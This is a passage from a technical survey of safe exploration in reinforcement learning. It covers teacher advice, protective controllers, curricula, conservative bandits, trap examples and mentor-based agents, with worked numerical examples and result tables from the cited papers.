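Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, present advice explicitly as a way to explore more safely. Their student learns to drive through junctions without traffic lights in a simulator. It asks a rule-based driver for help when either of two uncertainties is high compared with recent values. One is the disagreement between its heads. The other is the spread among the worse outcomes that it predicts for its intended action, which can stay high at a blind junction however much the student practises. The table shows how often the trained student crossed successfully. The budget is the share of training during which it could ask:

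| Advice during training | Success, dense traffic | Success, densest traffic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 55% |
| One step at a time, 50% budget | 67% | 53% |
| Five steps at a time, 25% budget | 69% | 58% |
| Five steps at a time, 50% budget | 74% | 61% |
| Five steps at a time, 75% budget | 64% | 47% |

Advice produced a better driver when it lasted long enough to show a whole manoeuvre and did not take up most of the training. The differences are modest, and each figure comes from three training runs, with a standard deviation of 3 to 9 percentage points in most cases. More importantly, the table covers only the finished policy driving alone. Abouelazm and colleagues do not report how many collisions the student had while learning, so we cannot tell from their results whether exploration became safer. Torrey and Taylor, Da Silva and colleagues, and Amir and colleagues also measured progress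 in separate test games, with exploration switched off.

Advice alone probably would not prevent many accidents, because random exploration continues after the budget is gone. Suppose the car explores in 5 per cent of its decisions, choosing at random among accelerating, holding its speed and braking. Even after it has learned to brake at 45 metres, it will fail to do so in 3.3 per cent of its approaches. Over 1,000 runs, that decision alone causes about 33 crashes. Advice could add to the danger if the teacher guides the student into a fast approach and the budget runs out just before the car has to brake.

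The importance measure also detects danger only if the teacher's values reflect it. A teacher that learned with a backup controller may never have held its speed at 45 metres. If it estimates that holding speed and accelerating are each worth −11 there, the state's importance is 2 instead of 94, and the teacher gives no advice. In *Pac-Man*, being caught only ends the game, so the value of avoiding a ghost comes from the points the player can still collect. Importance can therefore be low late in a game, when few points remain, even if a ghost is close.

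A student that asks when uncertain has the opposite weakness, because it does not ask when it is confidently wrong. Suppose it has held its speed at every distance down to 55 metres without harm. All five heads may then predict that holding speed is also safe at 45 metres. The variance of their predictions is close to zero, so the student drives on without asking and crashes. Da Silva and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on accurate estimates of uncertainty. In a master's thesis, Nuttall (2022) notes that many methods for requesting human help use the variance across several models, and that researchers have done little to compare this with alternatives.

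UOPD avoids this weakness because the teacher judges the student's response whether or not the student has doubts. But its score averages over the reasoning as well as the action. Suppose a response has 95 tokens of reasoning that each contribute 0.2 to the sum, and a dangerous action of 5 tokens that each contribute 4. The average is 0.39, well below the threshold of about 1.2 in the test with 93 tasks, so the action would go ahead. A target rate is also a poor limit for a safety rule, because if the teacher replaces 5 per cent of responses and 10 per cent are dangerous, at least half of the dangerous ones go ahead.

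A student can have both a backup controller that is always ready to take over and a limited budget of advice to help it learn faster. Researchers could train students with and without advice, all with the same backup controller, and count the takeovers. If the advised students needed fewer takeovers over the whole of training, that would be direct evidence that advice makes exploration safer.

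## Imperfect teachers and the withdrawal of help

A teacher with an advice budget stops helping when the budget runs out, whether or not the student is ready. A teacher that protects the student has to withdraw more carefully, because the student crashes if the protection ends too early and never learns anything the teacher does not allow if it lasts too long.

The teacher that underestimates the car's brakes can lower the score if it stays too long. If it takes over 85 metres from the wall at 20 m/s and brakes at 2.5 m/s², the car stops 5 metres short of the wall after eight seconds and scores −13. Holding speed for two more seconds and then braking at 5 m/s² would score −11.

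Huang and colleagues measured the same trade-off in their simulated lane changes, in medium traffic:

| Policy | Runs with a crash | Average speed | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher alone | 1% | 18.8 m/s | 30.4 |
| Untrained student | 75% | 20.3 m/s | 16.3 |
| Student after training with the teacher | 1% | 21.8 m/s | 47.3 |

The untrained student clearly needs this teacher, but a student that only matched it would miss more than a third of the available reward.

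Real-DRL's boundary never moves, so its teacher intervenes less only as the student improves and crosses the boundary less often. Other methods change the help itself by replacing one kind of rescue with another, reducing the reward for acting like the teacher, restricting takeovers to states where the teacher would do better, or making intervention harder to trigger.

### Changing the kind of help in stages

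*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues, 2020) starts from the way children learn to ride a bicycle. A child may begin with training wheels, then ride with a parent running alongside, and later wear only elbow and knee pads. Each keeps the child safe, but training wheels eventually get in the way. In the paper's method, the teacher is a program that chooses which protection a student gets and when to change it.

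Each protection is a *reset controller*, which is a set of trigger states and a rule for where to put the student when it enters one. The student receives no reward for a rescue, and its training problem limits the average number of rescues per run.

That limit bounds how often the student will fail after the teacher leaves. Suppose a policy needs at most 0.04 rescues per run on average, and fails despite the teacher in at most 1 per cent of runs. Without the teacher it will fail in at most 5 per cent of runs, because the teacher changes nothing in a run where it never steps in. For the student to be safe during training, every rescue must work, and the trigger states must surround the dangerous ones so that no single action can take the student from outside the trigger set into danger.

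A *curriculum* is a sequence of reset controllers with a rule for moving from one to the next. The student moves on when its average return is high enough and it breaks the teacher's limits rarely enough. A curriculum with one switch therefore has two controllers and two thresholds to set. Turchetta and colleagues search for good settings with *Bayesian optimisation*. The program trains a student under one curriculum, records how well the student performs at the end, and fits a statistical model to all the results so far. It then tries settings for which the model's predictions are promising or still uncertain, so the teacher learns across a series of students.

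They tested this on two simulated tasks. In *Frozen Lake*, the student crosses a grid of 100 squares to a goal without falling into the water, and one move in five slips sideways. A soft reset puts the student back where it was one step earlier, and a hard reset sends it back to the start. In *Lunar Lander*, a spacecraft has to land on a flat pad amid rough ground that it cannot sense. The trigger states there form a funnel above the pad. At a height of 0.1 units, the narrow funnel lets the craft drift 0.005 units beyond the edge of the pad and the wide one 0.2. The table shows results without the teacher, and the average number of failures per student during training:

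| Task | Help during training | Success afterwards | Failures in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | None | 76.8% | 3,076 |
| | Soft reset one square from the water | 85.0% | 0 |
| | Soft reset two squares from the water | 82.7% | 0 |
| | Hard reset one square from the water | 0% | 0 |
| | Learned curriculum (soft, then hard) | 96.0% | 0 |
| Lunar Lander | None | 88.5% | 1,251 |
| | Narrow funnel | 72.7% | 0.9 |
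| | Wide funnel | 79.2% | 3.5 |
| | Learned curriculum (narrow, then wide) | 89.2% | 1.7 |

Students trained with only the hard reset went back to the start so often that they never found the goal. Students trained with a soft reset found it, but they lost only one step when they made a mistake, while a mistake in the real task ends the run. The learned curriculum uses the soft reset until the student can reach the goal, then switches to the hard reset, which is closer to the real task. An earlier method, which had to retest the reset controllers on each new student, reached only 57.4 per cent.

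The lander's curriculum also worked for students it was not designed for. With noisy sensors, students trained under it succeeded in 83.4 per cent of landings after 2.6 failures in training, while students without a teacher succeeded in 86.0 per cent after 1,696 failures.

But the count of training failures leaves out some of the danger. To score a curriculum, Turchetta and colleagues let each finished student act without protection, and in *Frozen Lake* the search used 30 students, ten of them under curricula chosen at random. On a real machine, bad curricula would lead to crashes in these tests. Turchetta and colleagues suggest learning the curriculum in simulation and then using it to train physical machines, which would avoid those crashes if the simulation is close enough. The lander's students also failed in about 10 per cent of landings once the teacher had gone. At that rate, a student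 fails about as often in its first 17 landings without the teacher as in its whole training. The teacher's rescues were easy only because a simulator can stop a falling spacecraft instantly.

*Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) trains a single student instead of a series and adjusts a safety budget as that student learns, using rules of thumb to set the parameters of this process. This takes less computation, but the method can't use earlier students' results to improve the budget schedule.

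### Weakening the pull towards the teacher

A teacher can also influence the student through its reward. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) trains a teacher, called the guide, in a simulator or laboratory where accidents are acceptable. The guide learns to keep its safety cost within a limit, and earns a reward for the distance it moves at each step, which encourages it to explore. Because its training does not use the reward from the student's task, one guide can help many students with different tasks.

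Yang and colleagues prove that the guide's expected cost stays within the limit in the new task if the new limit is at least as loose as the old one and the information the guide receives captures everything that affects the cost. The guarantee doesn't cover, for example, a guide trained on dry asphalt and then used on ice.

The student's reward for an action a in state s becomes

r + β log p(a)

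where p(a) is the probability that the guide would choose a in that state. The weight β is the Lagrange multiplier from the student's own safety constraint, so the pull towards the guide weakens as the student becomes safer. If the guide would brake with probability 0.9 and accelerate with probability 0.01, the added term with β = 2 is −0.2 for braking and −9.2 for accelerating. With β = 0.1 the two differ by less than half a point, and the task's own reward mostly decides.

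A constant pull would make the student copy the guide's excessive caution. At 85 metres from the wall, holding speed for another half-second saves half a point if the car later brakes harder. If the guide holds its speed there with probability 0.1 and brakes with probability 0.9, the pull towards braking is 2.2β, which outweighs the half-point for any β above 0.23. *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Soft Expert Guidance* (2019) proves more generally that a penalty for departing from an imperfect expert can lead the student to a policy that is not optimal for the task. It recommends instead a constraint that lets the student differ from the expert by up to a set amount.

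Letting β fall solves the problem only in some tasks. A Lagrange multiplier can fall to zero if the best policy for the task also has a low safety cost. If the student could always earn more reward by exceeding its cost limit, as a car might by braking later, the multiplier has to stay above zero to keep it within the limit, so the pull towards the guide remains.

The reward affects only what the student learns, so Yang and colleagues also needed a rule for who acts, and they compared two. Under *linear decay*, the guide acts with a probability that starts at 1 and falls at a constant rate. Under *control switch*, the student starts every run, and the guide takes over for the rest of the run after the first unsafe event.

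In simulated navigation among hazards, the version with the control switch stayed within the cost limit throughout training. The only other method to do so used an expert already trained on the student's task. The mixture of guide and student did not stay safe under linear decay, which withdraws help on a fixed schedule regardless of how well the student is doing. Halfway through the schedule, the guide controls a random half of the decisions, so the student is in control at a critical moment about half the time.

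In further tests, the student broke the limit early in training when it alone collected data. When only the guide collected data, training was safe but the student did not learn a good safe policy. Keeping the pull constant or reducing it on a fixed schedule made no difference to safety, but the student took longer to reach a high return. Starting the student as a copy of a pre-trained policy did not keep it safe and sometimes slowed its learning.

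However, control switch would not keep the car from hitting the wall, because it acts after the first unsafe event. It worked in these tests because the limit applied to the total cost of a run, so a robot could touch a hazard a few times without exceeding it. If the first unsafe event is a crash, the cost signal has to start earlier, while the car can still stop.

### Letting the student overtake a weak teacher

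A trigger that compares actions cannot distinguish an improvement on the teacher's action from a mistake. At 85 metres, for example, the slow teacher would brake, while the student holds its speed. If every large difference leads to a takeover, the student can never become better than its teacher.

*Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (2023) presents TS2C, which bases takeovers on estimated value instead. In the example, holding speed at 85 metres is worth −11 if the student brakes properly afterwards, and the teacher's braking is worth −13, so a rule that compares these values leaves the student in control. At 45 metres, accelerating is worth about −103 and braking −9, so the teacher takes over. The slow teacher can therefore prevent the student's serious mistakes without stopping it from improving elsewhere.

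Such a rule depends on estimates for the actions that the teacher normally prevents, and if these are too high, the teacher does not take over. A rule based on expected return can also trade safety for speed. Suppose holding speed saves two points but adds a 1 per cent chance of a crash that loses about 95 points. The expected loss from the crash is just under one point, so the riskier action has the higher expected return. A separate limit on risk, or a backup controller with its own trigger, would prevent this.

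### Loosening the trigger

Huang and colleagues' system, SRATRL, loosens the rule for when the teacher takes over and weakens the student's pull towards the teacher's behavior over time. It closely resembles guided safe exploration, and Qisong Yang is an author of both papers. As in that method, the teacher learns in a simpler setting, where it is rewarded for moving instead of for the task. During the student's training, the teacher takes over when the safety cost exceeds a threshold τ and stays in control until the end of the run.

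At 20 m/s, the cost is zero if the gap to nearby vehicles is 24 metres or more, 0.5 at 12 metres, and 1 at no distance at all. With τ = 0.2, the teacher takes over when the gap falls below 19.2 metres. After every 4,000 steps, the program changes the threshold:

τ ← τ + κ(r* − r̂)

Here r̂ is the recent intervention rate, r* is a reference rate, and κ is a step size, which Huang and colleagues set to 0.5. The program keeps τ between zero and a fixed maximum. They tried four reference rates between 0.1 and 10 per cent, and 5 per cent gave the highest reward. At that setting, an intervention rate of 25 per cent lowers τ from 0.2 to 0.1, so the teacher takes over when the gap is 21.6 metres. A rate of 1 per cent raises τ from 0.2 to 0.22, so the teacher takes over at 18.7 metres.

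This formula pushes the rate further from 5 per cent. Above 5 per cent, the trigger tightens, which causes more takeovers and raises the rate again. The rate then falls only if the student improves. This is reasonable early in training, when the student needs close supervision. Below 5 per cent, the trigger loosens and the rate falls, and this repeats until the trigger reaches its maximum. A low rate may then mean only that the loose trigger rarely lets the teacher take over. If the student gets worse later, the teacher will take over only when the gaps are already small.

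The cost also doesn't depend on how fast the gap is closing. At 20 m/s it stays at zero until the gap shrinks to 24 metres, but the car in the wall example would need 40 metres to stop behind a stationary vehicle. No value of τ would therefore make the teacher act in time. This matters less in flowing traffic, where speeds are similar.

While the trigger controls who drives, the same added reward as in Yang and colleagues' method, β log p(a), pulls the student towards the teacher's habits. SRATRL also weights each of the teacher's recorded steps by

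ρ = (student's probability of the action) / (teacher's probability of the action)

within fixed upper and lower limits. Steps by the student have a weight of 1. If the teacher brakes with probability 0.8 where the student would do so with probability 0.2, the record counts for only a quarter, unless the lower limit is higher. Huang and colleagues use these weights to make learning more stable. The drawback is that the student learns least from a rescue exactly where it disagrees most with the teacher.

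They trained every system for 500,000 steps and then tested the students in light, medium and dense traffic. The table averages the three densities. EGPO is the rival with expert takeovers, and "copied teacher" is a student that starts from the teacher's policy and continues to learn:

| System | Runs with a crash | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| SRATRL | 1.3% | 21.7 m/s |
| SRATRL without the adaptive threshold | 7.3% | 19.5 m/s |
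| SRATRL without the pull | 2.7% | 21.3 m/s |
| SRATRL without the weights | 4.3% | 20.3 m/s |
| Fixed takeovers only | 36.7% | 20.3 m/s |
| EGPO | 2.7% | 20.9 m/s |
| Copied teacher | 3.3% | 20.3 m/s |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, no teacher | 5.3% | 20.3 m/s |
| SAC with a Lagrange multiplier, no teacher | 7.7% | 20.9 m/s |

Compared with PPO, SRATRL drove 6.9 per cent faster and crashed in 75 per cent fewer test runs, with between one and two crashes per 100 runs instead of about five. These results are for the student after training, but the training curves also show few crashes.

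Removing the adaptive threshold did more harm than removing the pull or the weights, which supports the idea that a teacher should withdraw help gradually. The weights helped too, despite their drawback. Most strikingly, fixed takeovers alone produced a much worse driver than no teacher at all. A student can become dependent on such a teacher, as the drone did on its safety filter. But EGPO also relies on takeovers and did far better, so how a student learns from them clearly matters too.

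In a further test, the students drove among vehicles that followed paths recorded on an American motorway. SRATRL crashed in 9 per cent of runs, the copied teacher in 10 per cent, EGPO in 11 and PPO in 15. SRATRL's advantage over the other systems with a teacher was small. The recorded vehicles could not brake or move aside for the student, which may account for some of the crashes.

### What SRATRL's return bound rules out

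Huang and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the return of the teacher and student together, J(mix), can differ from the return of the teacher alone, J(teacher):

|J(mix) − J(teacher)| ≤ √2 (1 − ω) R √(−log δ) / (1 − γ)²

R is the largest possible reward per step, and the student gives every action a probability of at least δ. The *effective intervention coefficient* ω is the share of the disagreement between teacher and student that occurs while the teacher is in control. If the teacher is in control wherever they disagree, ω is 1 and the two returns are equal.

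At the discount factor of 0.99 that they used, the bound is too loose to say anything in most cases. Dividing by (1 − γ)² multiplies it by 10,000. The student chooses among five actions, so δ can be at most 1/5, and √2 × √(−log 0.2) is about 1.79. The bound is therefore at least 17,900 × (1 − ω) × R. But the proof assumes rewards between 0 and R, so every return lies between 0 and R/(1 − γ), which is 100R. No two returns can differ by more than that. The theorem adds information only if

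17,900 × (1 − ω) < 100

which requires ω to be above about 0.994. This is the most favourable case, a student that chooses all five actions with equal probability. If its least likely action has a probability of 0.01, ω must exceed 0.997.

If the disagreement is spread evenly over all steps, ω equals the intervention rate. At the reference rate of 5 per cent, the bound then allows a difference of about 17,000R, which is 170 times the largest possible difference. The theorem can be informative only while the teacher makes nearly all the decisions that matter, so it stops being informative long before the teacher has withdrawn.

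A tight bound would be undesirable late in training anyway, since the student is supposed to outperform its teacher. The bound also applies to return, not crashes. Huang and colleagues do not claim steady improvement or guaranteed compliance with the safety limit, so the case for SRATRL depends on its test results.

### What students inherit from a cautious teacher

Some students have to act without a teacher as soon as they meet a new task. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) studies a neural network whose weights are fixed after training, so it adapts to a new task only by reading the record of what it has already tried there. In *algorithm distillation*, such a network learns to imitate records of another learner's progress, so that it copies how that learner improves and not just its final behaviour.

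Kwon and colleagues designed a teacher that searches cautiously under a cost budget. In the dark room task, it searches a grid of 169 squares for a hidden goal among 50 hidden obstacles. With its full budget of 15, it always tries a new move. With 5 left, it tries one with probability 0.4 and otherwise waits, but never more than twice in a row. It never repeats a move that incurred a cost. Once the teacher has found the goal, an expert policy follows the shortest known path that has incurred no cost so far. In two running tasks with a hidden speed limit, the teacher speeds up in small steps until it incurs a cost, and the expert then runs as fast as the remaining budget allows.

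They recorded this teacher with a strong expert and with a weak one that earned roughly half as much, and trained separate students on the records. The table shows how often each exceeded its budget and the student's return at the end, with the weak version before the slash and the strong one after it:

| Task | Teacher over budget | Student over budget | Student's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 5.3% / 5.0% | 25.0% / 23.9% | 0.709 / 1.087 |
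| Navigation, point robot | 25.8% / 11.5% | 17.0% / 14.0% | 0.205 / 0.142 |
| Navigation, car | 33.4% / 12.7% | 25.7% / 24.0% | 0.280 / 0.377 |
| Running, two legs | 25.6% / 12.3% | 17.3% / 29.8% | 166 / 463 |
| Running, four legs | 12.5% / 7.3% | 27.2% / 48.0% | 189 / 419 |

In four of the five tasks, the student of the stronger expert earned more reward. In both running tasks, however, the stronger expert exceeded its budget less often than the weak one, but its student exceeded the budget more often than the weak expert's student. A likely reason is that imitation training penalises a wrong action by how much it differs from the teacher's, not by the cost it incurs. An expert that runs just below the speed limit is safe, but a student that copies it and runs slightly too fast incurs a cost at every step. The student of a slower expert can exceed its teacher's speed by more before it breaks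 the limit.

The teachers were tested on the training tasks and the students on new, harder ones, so the difference between a teacher and its own student partly reflects task difficulty. Comparing students with each other is fairer because they took the same tests, but each student's result comes from three training runs.

Students also need to see how a teacher acts cautiously when little budget is left. Kwon and colleagues compared records in which the teacher's starting budget varied with records in which it was always the maximum. In the dark room, the varied records raised the student's return by 0.167 and reduced the share of runs over budget by 8.5 percentage points. In the navigation tasks, they nearly doubled the return but also raised the student's costs.

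As a further safeguard, Kwon and colleagues added a penalty on actions with a high predicted cost, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier that the program updates after every run. Students with the penalty had lower average costs than those without it in all five tasks, and lower returns in four. In the four-legged task, they exceeded the cost budget in 18 per cent of runs instead of 36 per cent, but by about 12 units each time instead of 6, so the average excess across all runs hardly changed. The penalty starts at zero in every new task, so the student's only protection during the first run is the cautious behaviour it has copied.

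## What caution costs, and what a learner cannot do alone

A cautious learner loses reward because it leaves promising actions untried. Theorists measure this loss as *regret*, the total reward the best policy would have earned minus the learner's total. If the best policy earns 1 point per step and the learner collects 950 points in 1,000 steps, its regret is 50.

Every learner has some regret because it has to find a good policy first, but how fast the regret grows is important. If it grows in proportion to time, the average loss per step stays the same. If it grows with the square root of time, a regret of 100 after 10,000 steps becomes 1,000 after a million, so the average loss per step falls from 0.01 to 0.001.

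### Paying for exploration out of safe steps

The simplest setting is a *multi-armed bandit*. The learner repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of actions whose average rewards it does not know, and no choice affects what happens later. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to try new versions of its website but can never afford to fall more than 10 per cent below its present revenue. They call the present version the default action. If its average reward is μ₀, the expected total after t steps must satisfy

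total ≥ (1 − α) μ₀ t

at every t, where α is the share of revenue the company can afford to lose.

Suppose the default earns 1 point per step and α is 0.1. After 100 safe steps the learner has 100 points and needs only 90, a surplus of 10. It can now take 11 steps that earn nothing, because 111 steps require 99.9 points, but a twelfth would break the limit. With α = 0.01, the same 100 safe steps allow only one step that earns nothing. Less risky experiments use up less of the surplus. At α = 0.1, an action that earns half a point uses 0.4 points of it, so the learner can take 25 such steps.

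The learner doesn't know in advance what an untried action earns, so Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, uses a worst-case estimate. It builds on UCB (*upper confidence bound*), a standard method that computes a range of plausible averages for each action and picks the action with the highest upper end. Before taking that action, Conservative UCB adds up the lower ends of the ranges for all its steps so far and for the proposed one. If the sum is high enough, it takes the proposed action, and otherwise it takes the default action. The lower end for an untried action is zero, so in the example the first experiment comes only after 9 safe steps at α = 0.1 and after 99 at α = 0.01.

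Wu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the algorithm respects the limit at every step and its regret after n steps is at most of the order of

√(nKL) + KL / (αμ₀)

where K is the number of alternatives to the default and L grows roughly with the logarithm of n. UCB without the limit has the first term as well, so the second is the price of caution. It is ten times higher if α is ten times smaller, but it hardly grows with time. A simpler scheme, which saves up first and then explores freely, multiplies the whole square-root term by about 1/(αμ₀). The proof assumes that the average rewards lie between 0 and 1 and never change, and that extreme random deviations are rare. The learner need not know the default's average beforehand.

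No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Wu and colleagues show that for some set of average rewards, the regret must be at least the larger of K/(51αμ₀) and √(Kn)/7.2. With four alternatives, 10,000 steps and μ₀ = 0.5, the first quantity is larger only if α is below about 0.6 per cent. A company that can tolerate a 10 per cent loss therefore gives up little reward in the long run by being cautious, and in simulations with that limit Conservative UCB eventually did nearly as well as UCB. The company gives up more if the rewards have no fixed averages and could change in the worst possible way. The extra regret in Wu and colleagues' bound then grows with 1/α² instead of 1/α, and they leave open whether a better algorithm could avoid this.

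However, the limit protects total reward and does not prevent accidents. If a crash loses only the reward for that run, the learner can crash 11 times after 100 safe runs. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter limit, under which the expected reward must reach (1 − α) of the baseline's in every round. Past safe steps then don't permit later risks, and at α = 0.1 the learner may never take an action that averages less than 0.9 points. It can still explore by altering the baseline action slightly, because the reward in that setting is a linear function of the action. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the limit to the running total but counts the rewards the learner actually receives, so bad luck also reduces its room to explore.

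### When an experiment changes the starting point

In reinforcement learning, going back to the baseline policy may not rebuild the learner's reserve of reward straight away. A shop that tries a new ordering rule can end up with empty shelves, and its old rule will then earn less than usual until the shelves are full again. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) therefore compares the expected reward of all the policies used so far with what the baseline would have achieved if it had been used from the start.

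Their algorithm keeps a range of models that fit its data and finds the policy that would do best under the most favourable of them. It then calculates the reward that policy would get under the least favourable one. If the total reward might fall below the limit, the algorithm follows the baseline for the next stretch instead. It also updates its models from the baseline's actions, so, like Real-DRL's student, it keeps learning while another policy is in control.

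Garcelon and colleagues prove that regret grows with the square root of time, as it does without the limit. But the number of steps under the baseline can also grow with the square root of time, whereas in a bandit it hardly grows. They tested the algorithm on a simulated shop with room for six items. The best policy earned 0.603 points a month and the baseline 0.565, so a manager who never experimented would earn about 2,660 points less than the best policy over the 70,000 simulated months. The algorithm stayed within the limit at every value of α they tried. The same method without the limit found a good policy sooner, but it broke the limit in a significant share of the first 15,000 months.

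*Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) requires the expected reward to stay close to the baseline's in every run. This prevents a learner from using many good runs to offset a few very bad ones later.

Garcelon and colleagues' proof covers only systems with finitely many states and actions, and the main version assumes that the designer knows how well the baseline performs. It also assumes that every policy eventually leads from any state to any other, a strong form of ergodicity. The theorem therefore quantifies the loss from mistakes that waste time or money, but does not cover mistakes that nobody can undo.

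### Two identical doors

A corridor has two doors that look the same. One leads to a room that gives 1 point per step forever, and the other leads to a trap that gives nothing. Neither room has a way out. The corridor gives half a point per step. The learner knows all this except which door leads to the trap.

Until it opens a door, the learner sees the same things whichever side the trap is on, so it must behave the same way in both cases. Let p be the probability that it ever opens the left door, and q the probability that it ever opens the right one. If the trap is on the left, the learner falls into it with probability p, and if it is on the right, with probability q. A learner that is certain to open a door some day has p + q = 1, so in at least one of the two cases it falls into the trap with a probability of at least 50 per cent. A learner is safe in both cases only if p = q = 0, which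 means it stays in the corridor for ever and loses half a point per step compared with the best policy.

No strategy reduces the average loss below half a point per step. Staying in the corridor loses half a point per step wherever the trap is. Going through a door loses a full point per step if the trap is behind it and nothing otherwise, which averages to the same loss. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a similar example with two actions, one of which leads to a trap, and concludes that every algorithm's regret must grow in proportion to time in at least one of the two cases.

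Kosoy describes two common ways theorists avoid this problem. Some assume there are no traps. Others divide time into runs and either return the learner to the start after each one or measure regret only within each run, taking what happened before it as given. By this last measure, a learner can fall into a trap and still have low regret, because in later runs the best policy is trapped too. This is acceptable for a simulator but not for a spacecraft or a surgical robot.

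The learner can solve the puzzle only with information from outside its own trials. This information can come from a backup controller's braking model, records of past crashes, or a person who knows the building.

### Agents that must try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show that exploration can be fatal even for an agent that aims for much less than low regret. Their argument has four premises:

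- The agent has one continuous life, and nobody returns it to the start after a mistake.
- It cannot rule out any computable environment in advance, meaning any environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate.
- It is *asymptotically optimal*. In every such environment, its expected future reward eventually approaches the best that is still possible from wherever it is by then. Even an agent in a trap meets this standard, because no policy could do better from there.
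- In the real environment, nothing the agent can do leads to almost the maximum reward for ever. Cohen and colleagues call this the *No Heaven* assumption.

Suppose an agent carries out some plan seven times, such as driving at full throttle for ten seconds, and never does so again. Its experience fits the real environment, but it fits equally well with one in which the eighth attempt brings the maximum reward for ever. That second environment is computable, so an asymptotically optimal agent must become nearly optimal there too. This agent doesn't, because it never makes the eighth attempt. The same argument applies to any other number of attempts, so an asymptotically optimal agent must carry out every computable plan of any finite length infinitely often in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

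Some of those plans are dangerous. If each attempt at one has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, the agent has at most a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 attempts and a 0.004 per cent chance of surviving 1,000. Its chance of surviving for ever is zero unless it eventually loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call that loss *incapacitation* because, they argue, an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability to act before it could no longer harm itself. They prove that, with probability 1, the agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated.

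*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents an agent that meets this standard, called Inq, which is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. The proof that Inq meets the standard requires that it look only a limited distance into the future.

The theorem shows that asymptotic optimality in every computable environment is a bad goal for a machine that can break. It does not imply that a protected student will crash. If a backup controller never fails, the student cannot cause a crash, so it counts as incapacitated even though it may drive very well. The theorem also gives no time limit, so an agent that meets all four premises might last for a very long time.

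The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that decides further exploration isn't worthwhile. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 per step from then on, but there is a 50 per cent chance that the date never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, and values scaled so that a reward of 1 per step for ever is worth 1, trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.59, against 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and still gets nothing, the probability that the date never comes rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent does better to stop. It may miss a large reward, but Cohen and colleagues consider stopping reasonable.

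### Asking an advisor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, argue that learning by trial and error works only if catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm, is impossible. They recommend giving an AI system in a high-stakes setting a designated supervisor it can ask for help. Limited advice is usually meant to speed up learning, but here it is meant to keep the learner out of traps. Asking for help is practical only if the learner needs less of it over time.

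Kosoy proved this for a method in which the learner, at each step, either acts or *delegates* to an advisor. When it delegates, the advisor acts in the environment, and the learner sees both the action and the result. In every state, the advisor must avoid actions that reduce the reward achievable in the long run, so it never enters a trap. It must also take one of the best long-run actions with a probability above some minimum ε.

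The learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the environment works and how the advisor would behave in it. It removes hypotheses once they become improbable enough. From time to time, it picks one at random, according to how probable each now is, and follows the best policy for it. An action is safe if, under every remaining hypothesis, the advisor might take it in the same situation. The learner takes safe actions itself and delegates to the advisor otherwise.

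In the corridor, the learner has two hypotheses, one for each position of the trap. An advisor that knew the trap was on the left would never open the left door, and likewise for the right, so the learner considers neither door safe and delegates. Suppose the advisor stays in the corridor nine times out of ten and otherwise opens the safe door. It then takes ten delegations on average for the advisor to open that door and show the learner where the trap is. This advisor is slow and mediocre, but it knows the trap's position, which the learner could not safely find out for itself.

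Kosoy's bounds depend on the horizon H = 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead the learner plans. The bound on total regret grows as H^(3/4), and the bound on the number of delegations as H^(1/4). If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on the average loss per step falls to a tenth and the bound on delegations rises only tenfold, so the learner becomes nearly independent of its advisor.

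The worst-case bound on the average loss becomes less useful as the number of hypotheses grows. It is informative only if it is below 1, the largest possible loss. If the theorem's unspecified constant is 1, this requires a horizon of about 900 steps for the corridor with its two hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses and everything else unchanged, it requires more than 90 trillion steps, which would take well over a million years at two decisions a second. Kosoy expects that other bounds are possible, for example in terms of the number of states and actions. The designer must also fix the horizon before learning starts, because the algorithm's settings depend on it.

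### Mentors in a world without a fixed list

Cohen and colleagues drop the finite list. Their agent, Mentee, considers all computable environments and a countable set of policies that its mentor might be following, which must include the mentor's actual policy. The probability that Mentee asks the mentor to act depends on how much it expects to learn from watching. When it doesn't ask, it does whatever it currently expects will earn the most reward.

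Mentee's probability of asking the mentor provably goes to zero, and its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. The probability goes to zero because Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty. If it kept expecting to learn a fixed amount from the mentor, it would have to gain infinite information over its lifetime. The mentor doesn't have to be good at the task.

In a test, Mentee moved around a grid of 100 squares, each with a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap. An agent that entered a trap lost 30 points at every step from then on. Other squares gave rewards. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee asked for help in about 7 per cent of steps.

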